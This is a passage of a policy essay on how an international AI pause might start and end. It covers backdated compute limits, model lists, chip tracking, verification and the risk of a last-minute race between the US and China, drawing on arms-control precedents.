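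Short notice also makes careful preparation harder. According to Daley, the test ban's monitoring system rested on two decades of joint work by seismologists from many countries. That work went ahead before governments had agreed to a ban, and AI specialists could likewise develop and test inspection methods before anyone sets a date. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends using the new American–Chinese dialogue to prepare verification measures, and the Center for American Progress, another think tank, wants the two governments to use it to discuss slowing AI. *The Scramble*, an essay from September, instead predicts a sudden emergency in which a president has to decide quickly with whatever tools exist. That would leave little time to rush, but it would also be hard to check whether anyone had.

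Governments could base the limit on what existed at a past date, so that nothing done afterward would count. MIRI's draft treaty comes close to this by basing its limits on the computing power behind AI systems that already existed in 2025 and seemed safe. Article IV of the version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets anyone do a training run of fewer than 10²² arithmetic operations without approval. A run above 10²⁴ would need an exception, granted by a two-thirds vote of the treaty agency's council. A giant run in the last months before the treaty would not raise either limit.

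A backdated limit on training would not be enough by itself, because developers would still have a reason to train models during the notice period if they could go on using them. The baseline would also have to cover use, with a list of models that existed on the chosen date and a ban on running newer ones. *The Closing Window* discusses a suitable technique, verifying that chips run only approved models. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for naming specific items, since it listed the ships to be scrapped.

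The country that is behind would object most to such a list, because it would freeze the gap at its full size. China used the years from 1992 to 1996 to narrow its gap, and the list would remove that chance. China would probably ask for something in return, such as more access to chips or to the approved American models. Inspectors would also struggle to prove when a company had trained a model unless they could read the chips' records.

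**A common start date.** If American AI companies stopped first, Chinese companies would have a chance to catch up, much as China's weapon designers did after the last American test, though a smaller chance than it seems. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted, because it has fewer new ideas to copy as it gets closer. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues on the same grounds that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, and suggests starting with domestic rules and then extending them abroad. This is reasonable for a modest slowdown, but a complete American halt would give China a reason to delay its own.

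If governments began counting chips when talks opened, the count would reveal a rush to buy them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods recommends tracking chips more than data centres, because many data centres do not train AI and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Inspectors would still have to check how the chips were used, since most chips that run AI can also train it.

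*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models competing companies and shows why early disclosure helps. A company is more tempted to break an agreement to go slowly the longer it can develop a stronger AI model unnoticed. If companies reveal their internal progress before release, the others can respond at once, and cheating brings less advantage. The same should hold for countries in the months before a pause.

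Inspection would also have to keep up with the growth in computing power. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months even during the pause, so the later a country cheats, the faster it could reach the frozen frontier. At the start, the leader has 12 months to respond before a cheating follower catches up. After 18.9 months, it has fewer than seven, and the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than either country gains by cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the pause impossible from the first day. A successful rush would shorten the response time further, because a follower that began the pause two months behind would have less catching up to do than one that began eight months behind.

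This is a problem for the best-known proposal for a long pause, the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", which Gan's paper was written to test. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Both countries would have six years to prepare for the pause, unless inspectors were already limiting what they could do.

A pause needs rules for how it ends as well as how it starts, because a country that expects it to end can prepare for that day, as the Soviet Union did before it resumed testing in 1961. Finke recommends that a new organisation decide, after a fixed period, on the conditions for relaxing the limit, and that any country wishing to withdraw earlier give four months' notice. The four months is based on the fastest anyone has built a large data centre, so the notice period would have to be shorter if construction became faster.

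A speed limit like Amodei's, unlike a full stop, would make companies wait between one generation of AI and the next without freezing anyone in second place. A laggard would lose less by not having finished before the rule began, so it would have less reason to hurry. The leader would have less to fear from a rival's last-minute gains, because it could still move ahead later. But a speed limit only delays dangerous AI. Someone who thinks the next generation is the dangerous one would need a full stop, and would have to accept the risk of a rush to get it.
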